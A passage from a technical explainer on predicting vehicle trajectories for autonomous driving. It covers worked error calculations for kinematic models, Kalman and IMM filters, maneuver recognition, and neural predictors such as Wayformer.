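A yaw-rate error similarly causes a position error, but sideways. If the estimate is off by δω, the predicted heading is off by δω·t after t seconds. For a car moving at speed v, the predicted position drifts sideways at a speed of about v·δω·t and ends up about ½·v·δω·t² from the correct path. The table applies these formulas to a car at 15 m/s.

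| Error in the estimate | After 1 s | After 3 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Speed, 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.2 m | 2.0 m |
| Heading, 1° | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |
| Acceleration, 0.5 m/s² | 0.3 m | 2.3 m | 6.3 m |
| Yaw rate, 0.02 radians per second | 0.2 m | 1.4 m | 3.8 m |

Errors in acceleration and yaw rate barely affect the prediction at one second but contribute the most error at five seconds. They are also the hardest to avoid, because software has to estimate both quantities from changes in measured positions.

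### Braking and turning after the prediction

Even a perfect estimate of a vehicle's current state would leave large errors. Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 15 m/s, and its driver starts braking at 3 m/s² just after the prediction is made. A constant-velocity (CV) model puts the car 15, 45 and 75 m ahead after one, three and five seconds. The car actually covers 13.5, 31.5 and 37.5 m, coming to a stop at five seconds, so the errors are 1.5, 13.5 and 37.5 m.

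A car travelling at 10 m/s that starts turning left at 0.3 radians (about 17°) per second is 26.1 m ahead and 12.6 m to the left after three seconds. The CV model predicts that it will be 30 m straight ahead, an error of about 13 m. The error is 1.5 m after one second and 35 m after five. These errors nearly match those of the braking car because turning at this rate and speed takes a sideways acceleration of 10 × 0.3 = 3 m/s². An acceleration that the model leaves out moves a car about ½·a·t² from its predicted position, whatever the direction of the acceleration.

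Models with constant acceleration or turn rate have the same problem when the driver stops braking or turning. Lefèvre and colleagues give the example of a driver who slows down for an intersection, turns at constant speed and then accelerates away. No single set of constants fits all three stages. If the car turning at 0.3 radians per second is three seconds into a 90° turn, its driver will straighten the wheel in 2.2 seconds. A constant turn rate and velocity (CTRV) model predicts that the car will keep turning, so its five-second prediction is off by about 11 m.

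The error depends on how much time has passed since the driver's action changed. If the braking driver waits two seconds before touching the pedal, the error at five seconds is 13.5 m instead of 37.5 m. The software makes new predictions several times a second, so it soon replaces a wrong one, but by then the ego vehicle has less time to slow down gently.

### Why a more detailed model can predict worse

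A constant-acceleration (CA) model would predict the braking car correctly until it stopped, if the software knew its acceleration. The simplest way to estimate acceleration is from the last three positions, p₁, p₂ and p₃, taken T seconds apart:

a = (p₃ − 2·p₂ + p₁) / T²

If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, an acceleration calculated from the last three positions, spaced T seconds apart, has an error of √6·σ/T². With 2 cm of noise and ten positions per second, that is 2.45 × 0.02 / 0.01 ≈ 4.9 m/s², more than most drivers' hardest braking. After six seconds, this produces a position error of ½ × 4.9 × 6² ≈ 88 m. The same noise causes an error of only 0.28 m/s in a speed calculated from the last two positions, which produces a position error of 1.7 m after six seconds.

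In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) cut the history from ten positions per second to one on Argoverse 2 city traffic. The constant-acceleration (CA) model's average error fell by about two fifths, although it remained larger than that of the constant-velocity (CV) model. Their explanation is that taking positions one second apart instead of a tenth of a second makes the error in the estimated acceleration 100 times smaller.

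Some engineers estimate acceleration but leave it out of the prediction. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026), a path planner for drones, tracks moving obstacles with a constant-acceleration filter because it can follow a person who stops or turns. It then predicts their motion with constant velocity, since an error in the estimated acceleration would cause a position error that grows with the square of the prediction horizon.

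Filtering reduces the error by using more than three positions. With the same 2 cm of noise, fitting a parabola to eleven positions spread over one second cuts the acceleration error from 4.9 to 0.14 m/s², leaving a position error of about 2.5 m after six seconds. But the estimate lags behind changes in acceleration, because the fit averages over the whole second. If the driver started braking at 3 m/s² half a second ago, the fit gives only 1.5 m/s², and this shortfall alone makes the five-second prediction wrong by 19 m.

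Averaging velocity over a longer time can cause more error than the noise it is meant to reduce. On vehicles in Argoverse 2, Gadzhiev and Morochko compared a constant-velocity model that took its velocity from the last two positions with one that averaged it over five seconds. Averaging raised the average displacement error from 4.65 m to 8.35 m. A five-second average gives the car's speed about two and a half seconds ago, which is 5 m/s too high if the car has been braking at 2 m/s².

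Filtering doesn't always reduce the error of a constant-acceleration (CA) model by much. *LaWM* (2026) compares simple predictors on objects tracked in video, using six frames of history. The CA model had a mean error of 0.744 on the benchmark's scale, and a Kalman filter reduced it only to 0.720. A constant-velocity model had an error of 0.449, and assuming the object stayed where it was gave 0.616.

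On highways, though, averaging recent measurements can make a more detailed model worthwhile. *AI2-Active Safety* (2025) tests several ways to predict the ego vehicle's path on highway recordings. Assuming constant velocity gave a final error of 3.60 m. Holding the latest acceleration and yaw rate constant reduced it to 2.20 m, and holding their recent averages constant reduced it to 1.69 m. Drivers on a highway change speed and direction gradually, so an average from the last few seconds is still roughly right for the next few.

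### A fork in the road

Suppose the car at 10 m/s is approaching a junction where half of all drivers go straight on and half turn left at 0.3 radians per second. Both groups drive identically until the turn begins. Three seconds later, a car that turns is about 13 m from where it would have been if it had gone straight.

A Kalman filter describes the car's future position with a Gaussian, which has one peak. If the drivers' positions in each group have a standard deviation of 1 m around the group's center, the Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance peaks midway between the groups and has a standard deviation of 6.7 m along the line joining them. Along that line, the Gaussian compares with the actual positions as follows:

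| Region | Drivers | Probability under the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 m of the midpoint | Under 0.1% | 35% |
| Within 2 m of either group's center | 95% | 29% |

Doubling the Gaussian's standard deviation lowers the probability near the two groups from 29% to 21%, because more of the probability falls where neither group goes. Halving the standard deviation lowers it to 16%. A planner using any of these distributions would give the most weight to avoiding the area between the branches, where there is almost never a car.

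Comparing predicted and measured covariances, as Mercat and colleagues did for their filter, can't reveal this problem, because the Gaussian in this example has the correct covariance but the wrong shape.

Lefèvre and colleagues suggest using a mixture of Gaussians, for example from a *switching Kalman filter*, which runs several filters with different motion models and switches between them. A mixture can put one peak on each branch. But the filter scores its motion models by how well they fit the measurements so far, and until the turn begins, a straight path fits them very well. To give the left branch a realistic probability, the software needs other information, such as a map, a turn signal or the way drivers usually slow down before turning.

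Gadzhiev and Morochko found indirect evidence of how little past motion can reveal about future motion. They trained neural networks on histories with ten positions per second and on histories with only one. The sparser histories increased the error by 20% for vehicles that went straight and by 22% for those that turned, a smaller difference than one might expect. Their likely explanation is that many vehicles follow a nearly straight path in the recorded history before a turn, so extra positions add little information about the turn.

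### How far ahead physics-based models work

Lefèvre and colleagues limit physics-based models to predictions of less than a second. They base this limit on what the models leave out and do not measure the errors. In their paper on *MixNet*, a predictor for autonomous racing, Karle, Török and colleagues (2022) allow up to two seconds if vehicles don't interact.

Both limits can be right, because the usable horizon depends on how hard drivers brake or turn and how large an error is acceptable. If the model leaves out a constant acceleration a, its position error reaches e after √(2e/a) seconds.

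| Acceleration left out | 0.5 m error | 2 m error | 5 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² (easing off the accelerator) | 1.4 s | 2.8 s | 4.5 s |
| 1 m/s² (gentle braking) | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 3.2 s |
| 3 m/s² (firm braking or a brisk turn) | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 1.8 s |
| 8 m/s² (emergency braking) | 0.4 s | 0.7 s | 1.1 s |

With a tolerance of 2 m, the survey's limit of less than a second is right for emergency braking but too strict for most other driving. In the NGSIM results, the CV filter's predictions two seconds ahead were still within 2 m in about four cases out of five, so a limit of one to two seconds describes freeway traffic better.

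Researchers have not agreed on how much prediction error a planner can tolerate. The common 2 m threshold is a convention, and the real tolerance depends on the direction of the error and on what the ego vehicle is about to do. If the ego vehicle is following a car at 30 m/s with a two-second gap (60 m), an error of 5 m along the road changes the gap by less than a tenth. A sideways error of 1 m matters more, because a 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m to spare on each side.

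Freeway driving suits a constant-velocity (CV) model, whose errors there are mostly along the road. The main exception is a lane change, which usually takes four to ten seconds. If the driver starts one just after the prediction is made, the predicted position ends up in the wrong lane. *A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios* (2021) reports that the average error of a CV model at five seconds was 5.0 m on highD, a dataset of German highways, and 6.9 m in the denser, sometimes stop-and-go traffic of NGSIM. Both figures are averages over random samples from the model, which makes them somewhat higher than the error of a single predicted path.

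At an intersection, an error in a car's predicted position along the road can decide whether two cars collide. Suppose the ego vehicle needs four seconds to turn left and clear the path of an oncoming car that is 70 m away and travelling at 50 km/h. At constant speed, the oncoming car will still be 14 m short of the crossing point after four seconds. If its driver accelerates at 1.8 m/s² instead, the car will reach that point just as the ego vehicle is leaving it. If the driver slows down or turns off, a constant-speed prediction can be just as far off but may only make the ego vehicle wait unnecessarily.

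Average errors at intersections can understate how poorly physics-based models predict turning vehicles. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) tests three CV baselines on real traffic, and the best had an average error of 0.96 m at two seconds, 2.45 m at five and 3.61 m at ten. The five-second error is about half that on the German highways. One likely reason is that cars at a signalized intersection move slowly or wait at a red light, and a stationary car is easy to predict. *PRISA* (2026) reports that CV and CA models become substantially worse for turning vehicles, which are involved in most conflicts at intersections, even over a horizon of only 2.4 s.

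Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021), in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, used a Kalman filter's error to measure how difficult each recorded case was to predict. Straight-line projection worked well for the large majority of cases in the pedestrian data they plotted. They argue that traffic data in general has the same imbalance. The most dangerous situations, in which someone has to swerve around a nearby road user, are rare, and fatal collisions do not appear in the datasets at all. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a constant-velocity model is safe.

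### The best constant-input model, chosen with hindsight

Choosing a better motion model for each car might seem to solve much of the problem. Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (2019), in *CoverNet*, measured how much it could help with what they call a *physics oracle*. From each vehicle's current velocity, acceleration and yaw rate, they made four predictions:

- constant velocity and heading
- constant velocity and yaw rate
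- constant acceleration and heading
- constant acceleration and yaw rate

They then compared all four with what the vehicle did and kept the one with the lowest average error.

They tested the oracle over six seconds on nuScenes and on their own recordings from Singapore, leaving out vehicles that stayed still. The hit rate is the share of vehicles that stayed within 2 m of the prediction for all six seconds.

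| Dataset | Predictor | Average error (ADE) | Final error (FDE) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Constant velocity and heading | 4.61 m | 11.21 m | 9% |
| nuScenes | Physics oracle | 3.70 m | 9.09 m | 12% |
| Own recordings | Constant velocity and heading | 3.63 m | 9.86 m | 22% |
| Own recordings | Physics oracle | 1.88 m | 5.72 m | 31% |

On nuScenes, choosing the best model in hindsight removed only about a fifth of the error. The rest comes from errors in the estimated state and from drivers who changed what they were doing within the six-second prediction horizon. Even a steady acceleration of 0.5 m/s² causes a 9 m error at six seconds if the model leaves it out.

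The oracle helped more on the Singapore recordings, where it nearly halved the average error. These had ten positions per second, compared with two in nuScenes, so better estimates of acceleration and yaw rate may be part of the reason. The traffic also differed, and the published figures can't separate the two effects.

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (Messaoud, Deo and colleagues, 2020) tested a neural network with access to a map and the neighboring vehicles. When limited to a single prediction on nuScenes, the network did little better than the oracle. Both had an average error of 3.69 m, and the final error was 8.57 m for the network and 9.06 m for the oracle. However, the oracle's prediction was chosen using the vehicle's actual path. When the best of the network's five most probable predictions was chosen the same way, its average error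 fell to 1.81 m, about half that of the oracle.

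## Recognizing the maneuver to extend the usable horizon

A driver who has begun a lane change will usually finish it near the center of the next lane a few seconds later. A motion model has no information about lanes, so it extends the car's slight sideways motion indefinitely. Maneuver-based prediction software first recognizes what the driver is doing, then predicts a typical way of completing that maneuver.

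### Recognizing a maneuver from motion alone

An *interacting multiple model* (IMM) filter runs several Kalman filters side by side, each with its own motion model, and keeps a probability for each model. Törő, Bécsi and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and Performance Evaluation of Multiple-Model State Estimation Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicle*, set out the cycle that it repeats for every measurement:

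1. Mix the estimates. The driver may have changed maneuver since the last measurement, so a fixed table gives the probability πij of switching from model i to model j. If μi is the previous probability of model i, the probability of model j before the new measurement is cj = Σi πij·μi. Each Kalman filter starts from a weighted average of all the filters' estimates, in which model i has the weight πij·μi / cj.
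2. Run the filters. Each one predicts the next position with its own model and corrects the result with the measurement.
3. Update the model probabilities. The likelihood Lj is the probability density that filter j gave to the measurement. The new probability of model j is Lj·cj, divided by the sum of these products over all models.
4. Combine the filters' estimates into one average, weighted by the new probabilities.

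For example, suppose a filter tracks how far a car is to the left of its lane's center, five times a second. The car has no sideways motion in the lane-keeping model and moves left at 1 m/s in the lane-change model. (*iMHS* (2021) uses a similar pair, constant sideways position and constant sideways velocity, to detect lane changes in the I-80 recordings.) At each step, there is a 5% chance that the driver switches from one maneuver to the other. The standard deviation is 0.1 m for each model's starting estimate, 0.05 m for random motion per step and 0.15 m for the measurement. The measurement puts the car 0.30 m left of center.

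| | Lane keeping | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Previous probability | 90% | 10% |
| Previous position | 0.00 m | 0.10 m |
| Probability after mixing | 86% | 14% |
| Position after mixing | 0.00 m | 0.07 m |
| Predicted position | 0.00 m | 0.27 m |
| Likelihood of measuring 0.30 m | 0.59 | 2.04 |
| New probability | 64% | 36% |
| Corrected position | 0.11 m | 0.28 m |

The combined estimate is 0.64 × 0.11 + 0.36 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17 m. If the next measurement is 0.50 m, the probability of a lane change rises to 84%.

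As with the car approaching a junction, the filter cannot detect the maneuver until the motion changes. As long as the measurements stay at the lane's center, its estimated probability of a lane change settles at about 3%, even if the driver has already decided to overtake.

A higher switching probability speeds up the reaction. At 20% instead of 5%, the first measurement alone raises the probability of a lane change to 53%. But 0.30 m is only two standard deviations of measurement noise, so a car in the center of its lane will occasionally produce the same reading and trigger a false alarm.

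Törő and colleagues studied this compromise in a simulation of a car at 30 m/s that alternated between straight driving and turns, with one radar measurement per second. In one setting, an IMM filter identified the correct model 67% of the time on a route with many turns and 76% of the time on a straighter one. On the route with many turns, a single constant-turn filter had a position RMSE of 4.9 m, compared with 7.4 m for the IMM filter. On the straighter route, the IMM filter was more accurate, with an RMSE of 8.4 m compared with 12.1 m for the constant-turn filter.

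*How would surround vehicles move?* (Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi, 2018) gives an example of the delay from real freeway traffic, using an IMM filter that combines the CV, CA and CTRV models. As a car in front got closer to the ego vehicle, the filter gave a high probability to constant velocity and predicted that the gap would become dangerously small. The driver then braked, the probability shifted toward constant acceleration, and the prediction improved.

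Recognizing the right motion model is also not enough for a long prediction. The lane-change model in the example moves the car 5 m sideways in five seconds, but the center of the neighboring lane is only 3.5 m away.

### Completing a lane change with a polynomial

*Vehicle Trajectory Prediction based on Motion Model and Maneuver Recognition* (Houenou, Bonnifait and colleagues, 2013) presents a four-step method that uses the lanes to work out where a maneuver will end.

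To recognize the maneuver, the predictor first fits a curve to the car's recent path and compares it with the center lines of the lanes. A path parallel to the center line of the car's current lane indicates lane keeping, and one that bends toward a neighboring center line indicates a change into that lane.

The software then generates possible paths from the car's present state to the center of that lane. Fifth-degree polynomials suit this task because they have six coefficients, just enough to fix the position, speed and acceleration at both ends. For a car that starts and ends with no sideways speed or acceleration, the sideways position in a lane change of width W and duration D is

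y(t) = W·(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), with τ = t/D

Different durations give different paths, and the software picks the one that minimizes an objective function, which allows it to favor a comfortable path over an abrupt one. For a lane change of width W and duration D, the peak sideways acceleration is about 5.8·W/D². Moving over by 3.5 m therefore takes 2.2 m/s² over three seconds, 0.8 m/s² over five and 0.4 m/s² over seven.

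Finally, the method blends the chosen path with a prediction that holds the yaw rate and acceleration constant (the CTRA model):

position(t) = w(t)·CTRA position + (1 − w(t))·maneuver position

The weight w falls from 1 to 0 over the prediction, so the motion model determines the near future, where it is accurate, and the maneuver determines the rest.

Houenou and colleagues tested the method on recordings of human driving. They report that it recognized maneuvers with a high success rate and that combining the two predictions improved accuracy.

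The polynomial shows how large a motion model's error can be when the model doesn't recognize the maneuver. In a five-second lane change of 3.5 m, the sideways acceleration peaks after about 1.1 s. A model that holds the yaw rate constant from then on predicts that the car will be 7.4 m to the side after another 3.5 s. By then the driver has steered back and the car is 3.5 m to the side, so the prediction is off by 3.9 m.

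The maneuver-based path helps only once the software has recognized the lane change. If the software predicts lane keeping just as the driver begins the same five-second lane change, its predicted position is off by 2.9 m after 3.5 s. The error is similar if the software predicts a lane change when the driver is only drifting within the lane.

The same approach can predict changes in speed. *Adaptive vehicle longitudinal trajectory prediction for automated highway driving* describes a Kalman filter that assumes constant acceleration until its innovations, the gaps between measured and predicted values, reveal a maneuver. The predictor then switches to a fifth-degree polynomial. In a highway merge recorded on a driving simulator, this method was more accurate than assuming constant acceleration throughout.

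### Learning typical executions from recordings

Engineers can take the path from recorded traffic instead of designing it. Lefèvre and colleagues describe methods that group past trajectories into clusters, such as all the left turns at one intersection, and represent each cluster by one or more *prototype trajectories*. Software compares the path a car has driven so far with each prototype, for example by the average distance between them, and uses the rest of the closest prototype as the forecast. *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (2019) applies the idea to freeways.

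Prototypes handle timing poorly. Two drivers may follow the same path through an intersection, but if one waits ten seconds at the stop line, their positions at the same moment are far apart. Covering all such variations would take very many prototypes. *Gaussian processes*, which describe a distribution of curves, allow for some of this variation. In a simple implementation, however, their computing time grows with the cube of the number of training points, and they can generate paths that no car could drive.

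A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) handles differences in timing better. It represents a maneuver as a sequence of stages that the software cannot observe directly, each with its own typical positions and speeds. At each time step, the car either stays in the same stage or moves to the next, so the same sequence can fit both slow and fast lane changes.

Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi trained one HMM for each of ten freeway maneuvers, defined relative to the ego vehicle. Four are ways of passing or being passed in another lane, two are overtakes, two are cut-ins and two are drifts into the ego vehicle's lane. Each HMM takes three seconds of a car's positions and velocities and calculates how probable they are under its maneuver. The software selects the maneuver whose HMM gives the highest probability.

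A separate *Gaussian mixture model* for each maneuver then predicts the next five seconds. It describes how past and future motion vary together, using a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. Each component of the mixture predicts the future f from the observed history h as

f = mf + Σfh·Σhh⁻¹·(h − mh)

Here mh and mf are the component's average history and future, Σhh describes how histories vary, and Σfh describes how futures vary with them. A car that has been faster than average therefore gets a faster prediction. The final forecast averages the mixture's prediction and the IMM filter's prediction.

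The recordings came from cameras on a car driving on Californian freeways. The table gives the mean error five seconds ahead.

| Predictor | All vehicles | Overtakes and cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| IMM filter alone | 2.36 m | 2.90 m |
| With one mixture for all traffic | 2.24 m | 2.68 m |
| With one mixture per maneuver | 2.20 m | 2.49 m |

The HMMs identified the correct maneuver in 83.5% of all cases but in only 55.9% of overtakes and cut-ins. Even so, sorting the traffic by maneuver cut the error by 0.19 m in those cases, compared with 0.04 m across all vehicles. Most of the gain across all vehicles came from the single mixture, which needs no maneuver labels. One second ahead, the predictors were about equally accurate.

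The overall gain was small partly because most of the vehicles were passing in another lane at nearly constant speed, and partly because a correct maneuver label leaves the speed uncertain. The constant-velocity filter's errors on NGSIM were mostly along the road, and knowing that a driver is keeping the lane does little to reduce them.

### How early software can recognize a lane change

Published studies use different reference points to measure how early a maneuver is recognized. Some count back from when the car crosses the lane marking, about halfway through the maneuver. In a five-second lane change, the driver has not yet begun three seconds before the crossing, but one second before it the car is already moving sideways at 0.9 m/s.

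*DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) tests how well an IMM filter recognizes lane keeping and left and right lane changes in highD, a dataset of German highway traffic. It measures performance with *macro F1*, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of maneuvers found, gives each class equal weight, and equals 1 for a perfect result.

| Time before crossing | Plain IMM filter | With learned corrections |
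|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 2 s | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 3 s | 0.45 | 0.88 |

A small neural network corrects both the switching probabilities and the likelihoods, using inputs that include the gaps to surrounding vehicles and their relative speeds. For example, a slow truck ahead and a free lane to the left can raise the probability of a left lane change before the car moves sideways.

Missing context cannot fully explain the plain filter's low scores, though. The sideways motion should be easy to detect one second before the crossing, so the filter's fixed settings were probably poorly suited to the task.

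Byun and Kong's method is only partly interpretable. They consider it interpretable because the final decision always comes from the IMM filter's probabilities, but the network's corrections can multiply a switching probability by up to about 90 before the software rescales the probabilities. The network can therefore largely determine the outcome, and its corrections are no easier to explain than the output of any other network.

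In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) used a hidden Markov model whose three hidden states are lane keeping, left change and right change. They compared two ways of linking these states to the observations: Gaussian mixtures and boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees). Each version had to predict whether the car would change lane within a given time. The transformer (a type of neural network) is from an earlier study, which probably used different test cases.

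| Lane change within | Gaussian mixtures | Boosted trees | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 96.6% | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 s | 91.7% | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| 5 s | 80.0% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 80.6% | 89.2% | 83.9% |

These accuracies all come from test sets in which half the cases are lane changes. Lane changes are much rarer on a real highway, so false alarms matter more. In a similar four-second test, the boosted trees recognized 98.3% of lane-keeping cases and about 93% of lane changes. At those rates, nearly half of the alarms would be false if only one moment in 50 came within four seconds of a lane change.

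Software can sometimes recognize a lane change before it starts. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.89 for left changes and 0.87 for right changes on NGSIM data, three seconds before the labeled start of the maneuver. The result depends on how the start is labeled, since a late label leaves some sideways motion in the input.

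### Maps, fixed lists and other drivers

A maneuver-based predictor depends on the information that defines its maneuvers. The method of Houenou and colleagues requires lane center lines, so an outdated map or temporary markings at roadworks can make it predict a path to the wrong place. Prototype trajectories recorded at one intersection work only at intersections with a similar layout. Lefèvre and colleagues note that a method is easier to use on unfamiliar roads if it recognizes the driver's intention from more general cues, such as speed, distance to the intersection and turn signals.

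A fixed list also forces every driver into one of its categories. None of the ten freeway maneuvers covers a driver who swerves around debris or pulls over onto the shoulder. Some systems add a catch-all class for such cases, which flags unusual behavior but has no typical path to use as a prediction.

Drivers perform the same maneuver differently, so a correct label doesn't fully determine the vehicle's path. Three seconds into a 3.5 m lane change, a driver who takes five seconds to complete it has moved 2.4 m sideways, while one who takes eight seconds has moved only 1.0 m. A predictor that uses one typical execution will be wrong for at least one of them.

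Recognizing each car's maneuver separately can produce combinations that are impossible in practice, such as a car moving into an occupied lane. Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi address this with a module that chooses maneuvers for all the cars together. It penalizes each maneuver to which the HMM assigns a low probability and each pair of predicted paths that come close together, then selects the combination with the lowest total penalty. In one case, the HMM predicted that a car would overtake on the left, where other vehicles blocked the way. The module changed the prediction to an overtake on the right, which is what the driver did.

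The module raised recognition accuracy from 83.5% to 84.2% overall and from 84.8% to 87.2% in stop-and-go traffic, but reduced the five-second error across all vehicles by only 2 cm. The full system could still update its predictions about six times a second. *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Modal Obstacle Uncertainty Predictions* (2022) instead builds interactions into an IMM filter with seven lane-dependent maneuvers.

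One argument for predicting named maneuvers is that an engineer can check the predicted probabilities. If the software gives a left lane change a probability of 80%, the engineer can count how often drivers in such cases moved left. Kılınç and colleagues did this for lane changes in either direction and found that the probabilities from their Gaussian mixtures were off by 9 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to separate recordings reduced this error to about 4 points.

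These methods also need little data and computing power. Kılınç and colleagues trained their Gaussian mixtures on a laptop in 0.4 s, and Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi used only about 45 minutes of driving. Rare maneuvers require more data, however. Those 45 minutes contained only eight overtakes on the left and eight cut-ins from the left. The researchers added mirrored and shifted copies of the trajectories, but the small number of originals may be one reason the software misclassified nearly half of these maneuvers.

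## Training a network to predict from motion, neighbors and the map

In maneuver-based methods, an engineer lists the maneuvers and chooses the cues that reveal them. A neural network can learn patterns from recorded traffic without such a list. The network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the function's output gets closer to what the recorded vehicles did next.

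Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, 40 m from a red light. A constant-velocity model predicts that it will drive through the light. Most recorded drivers in that position stopped, so a network that receives the state of the light can predict the braking before it begins. If the network predicts steady braking to a stop at the line, which takes 2.4 m/s², the two predictions are 11 m apart after three seconds.

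### What neighboring cars add

Deo and Trivedi measured how much the motion of other cars helps predict a car's motion on the NGSIM freeways. Their network summarizes the past three seconds of each car's motion with a *long short-term memory* (LSTM), a component that processes the positions one at a time and updates a list of 64 numbers after each. It places the neighbors' summaries in a grid of 3 lanes by 13 rows, centered on the car whose motion it predicts. Each row covers 15 feet (4.6 m), about one car length.

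*Convolutional* layers then condense the grid by applying the same small set of weights at every position. Deo and Trivedi call this step convolutional social pooling. A second LSTM turns the result into a Gaussian for each future moment. The table gives the RMSE.

| Predictor | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity Kalman filter | 0.73 m | 3.13 m | 6.68 m |
| Maneuver-based mixtures with interactions | 0.66 m | 2.75 m | 5.99 m |
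| Network, the car's own history only | 0.68 m | 2.91 m | 6.27 m |
| Network with neighbors | 0.61 m | 2.09 m | 4.37 m |
| Network with neighbors and six maneuvers | 0.62 m | 2.13 m | 4.52 m |

On these freeways, adding information about neighboring cars reduced the error far more than replacing the motion equation with a network. At five seconds, the network that received only the car's own history had an error 0.41 m lower than the constant-velocity model. Adding the neighbors lowered the error by another 1.90 m, or 82% of the total reduction. The history-only network was slightly less accurate than the older maneuver-based method of Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi, which takes other cars into account.

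Neighbors help because most of the prediction error on a freeway is in a car's position along the road. If a car at 15 m/s is 30 m behind one at 10 m/s, a constant-velocity model predicts that the gap will shrink to 5 m in five seconds. A driver who slows steadily to 10 m/s over those five seconds covers 12.5 m less than the model predicts. In one of Deo and Trivedi's example scenes, the network predicted that a car would brake because the cars ahead were slowing, although the car's own motion showed no sign of it.

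Deo and Trivedi also tested whether the network could handle arrangements of cars that were not in its training data. They trained it only on scenes with no cars in the odd-numbered rows of the predicted car's lane, then tested it only on scenes with no cars in the even-numbered rows. Convolutional pooling lost some accuracy, while an older form of pooling, with separate weights for every cell, lost nearly all the benefit of including the neighbors.

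Deo and Trivedi tested on a quarter of the trajectories from each recording, so the test cars drove through the same congestion as the training cars. The gain they report could be smaller on another freeway.

### Maps as images and as lines

City driving requires a map, which early networks received as an image. In *MultiPath*, Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019) at Waymo developed a network that uses a top-down image of 400 × 400 pixels covering 80 × 80 m, so each pixel is 20 cm wide. The image's 15 layers show the lanes, the distance to the road edge, the speed limit, and the traffic lights and vehicles over the past second. Each scene therefore contains 2.4 million values.

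Chai and colleagues also trained the network without the road and traffic light layers. Over six seconds, the average error of its most probable trajectory rose from 1.18 to 1.44 m, and the final error from 2.93 to 3.71 m. A straight line fitted to each vehicle's recent positions had an average error of 3.26 m. The network therefore kept most of its improvement over the straight line without the map, though it still had the other vehicles as input. The researchers had also limited the share of straight driving in the data, which put the straight line at a disadvantage.

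*VectorNet* (2020) replaces the image with *polylines*, chains of short straight segments that each represent a lane boundary, crosswalk or vehicle track. One part of the network combines the segments of each polyline, and another relates the polylines to each other. *VectorNet* was more accurate than an image-based network and needed much less computation. On the Argoverse dataset, it reduced the best published three-second error for a single prediction from 4.17 to 4.01 m. Most later predictors also use polylines.

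### One scene through a transformer

A *transformer* is a network built from *attention*, an operation that lets each item in the input draw information from every other item. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) uses attention for all types of input. To illustrate the steps, suppose the car approaching a junction at 10 m/s has a green light and another car is coming the other way.

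Wayformer takes as input the recent states of the car and its nearest neighbors, along with the nearest road segments and traffic lights. On Waymo's data, the vehicle states cover one second and include turn signals. The software shifts and rotates the scene so that the predicted car is at the origin and faces a fixed direction. A left turn then has the same coordinates whether the car was heading north or east. Each type of input has its own set of weights, which convert every item into a list of the same length, for example 128 numbers.

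Attention then calculates a score for each pair of items and converts each item's scores into weights that add up to one. If the predicted car scores 2 with the oncoming car, 1 with the left-turn lane and 0 with a parked car, the weights are e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 67%, 24% and 9%. The car's new list of numbers mixes information from the three items in those proportions. Training determines the scores, so engineers don't have to specify that oncoming traffic matters for a left turn.

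Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 500 items make 250,000 pairs in each layer. Nayakanti and colleagues tested ways to reduce it, such as condensing the input into fewer items in the first layer, which reduced accuracy only slightly. They also compared processing each type of input separately with mixing all types from the start. Separate processing worked best for models that had to respond within 16 ms, while mixing from the start did as well as any alternative when more time was available.

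The decoder starts from a set of learned lists of numbers called *queries*, one for each mode. For each query, it uses attention to collect information from the encoded scene. The network converts the result into a score for the mode and a trajectory with four numbers at each future moment: the expected position in two directions and the standard deviation in each. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula it uses for attention weights. The benchmark version has 64 queries, and a final step merges their trajectories into six.

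For the car at the junction, the network might assign a 40% probability to continuing straight at constant speed, 15% to going straight but slowing down, 30% to turning left after the oncoming car passes and 15% to turning left before it passes.

### Learning several futures from one recording

Each recording contains only one future, so a network has to learn about alternatives from similar scenes that ended differently. The *loss*, the number that training minimizes, determines whether it learns them.

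Suppose the car is equally likely to be at (30, 0) or (26, 12.6) after three seconds. The midpoint, (28, 6.3), is about 6.6 m from each.

| Prediction | Average squared error | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always (30, 0) | 87 m² | 6.6 m |
| Always the midpoint | 44 m² | 6.6 m |
| Both endpoints, scoring only the closer one | 0 | 0 |

A network with a single output trained on squared error will predict the midpoint between the two endpoints, because the midpoint minimizes squared error in training just as it minimizes RMSE in scoring. Training on plain distance doesn't solve the problem, since every point on the line between the endpoints has the same average distance to them, 6.6 m.

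Most current predictors avoid the midpoint with a *winner-take-all* loss. It finds the predicted trajectory k closest to the recording and ignores the shape of the others:

loss = −log pₖ − Σₜ log N(yₜ; μₖₜ, σₖₜ)

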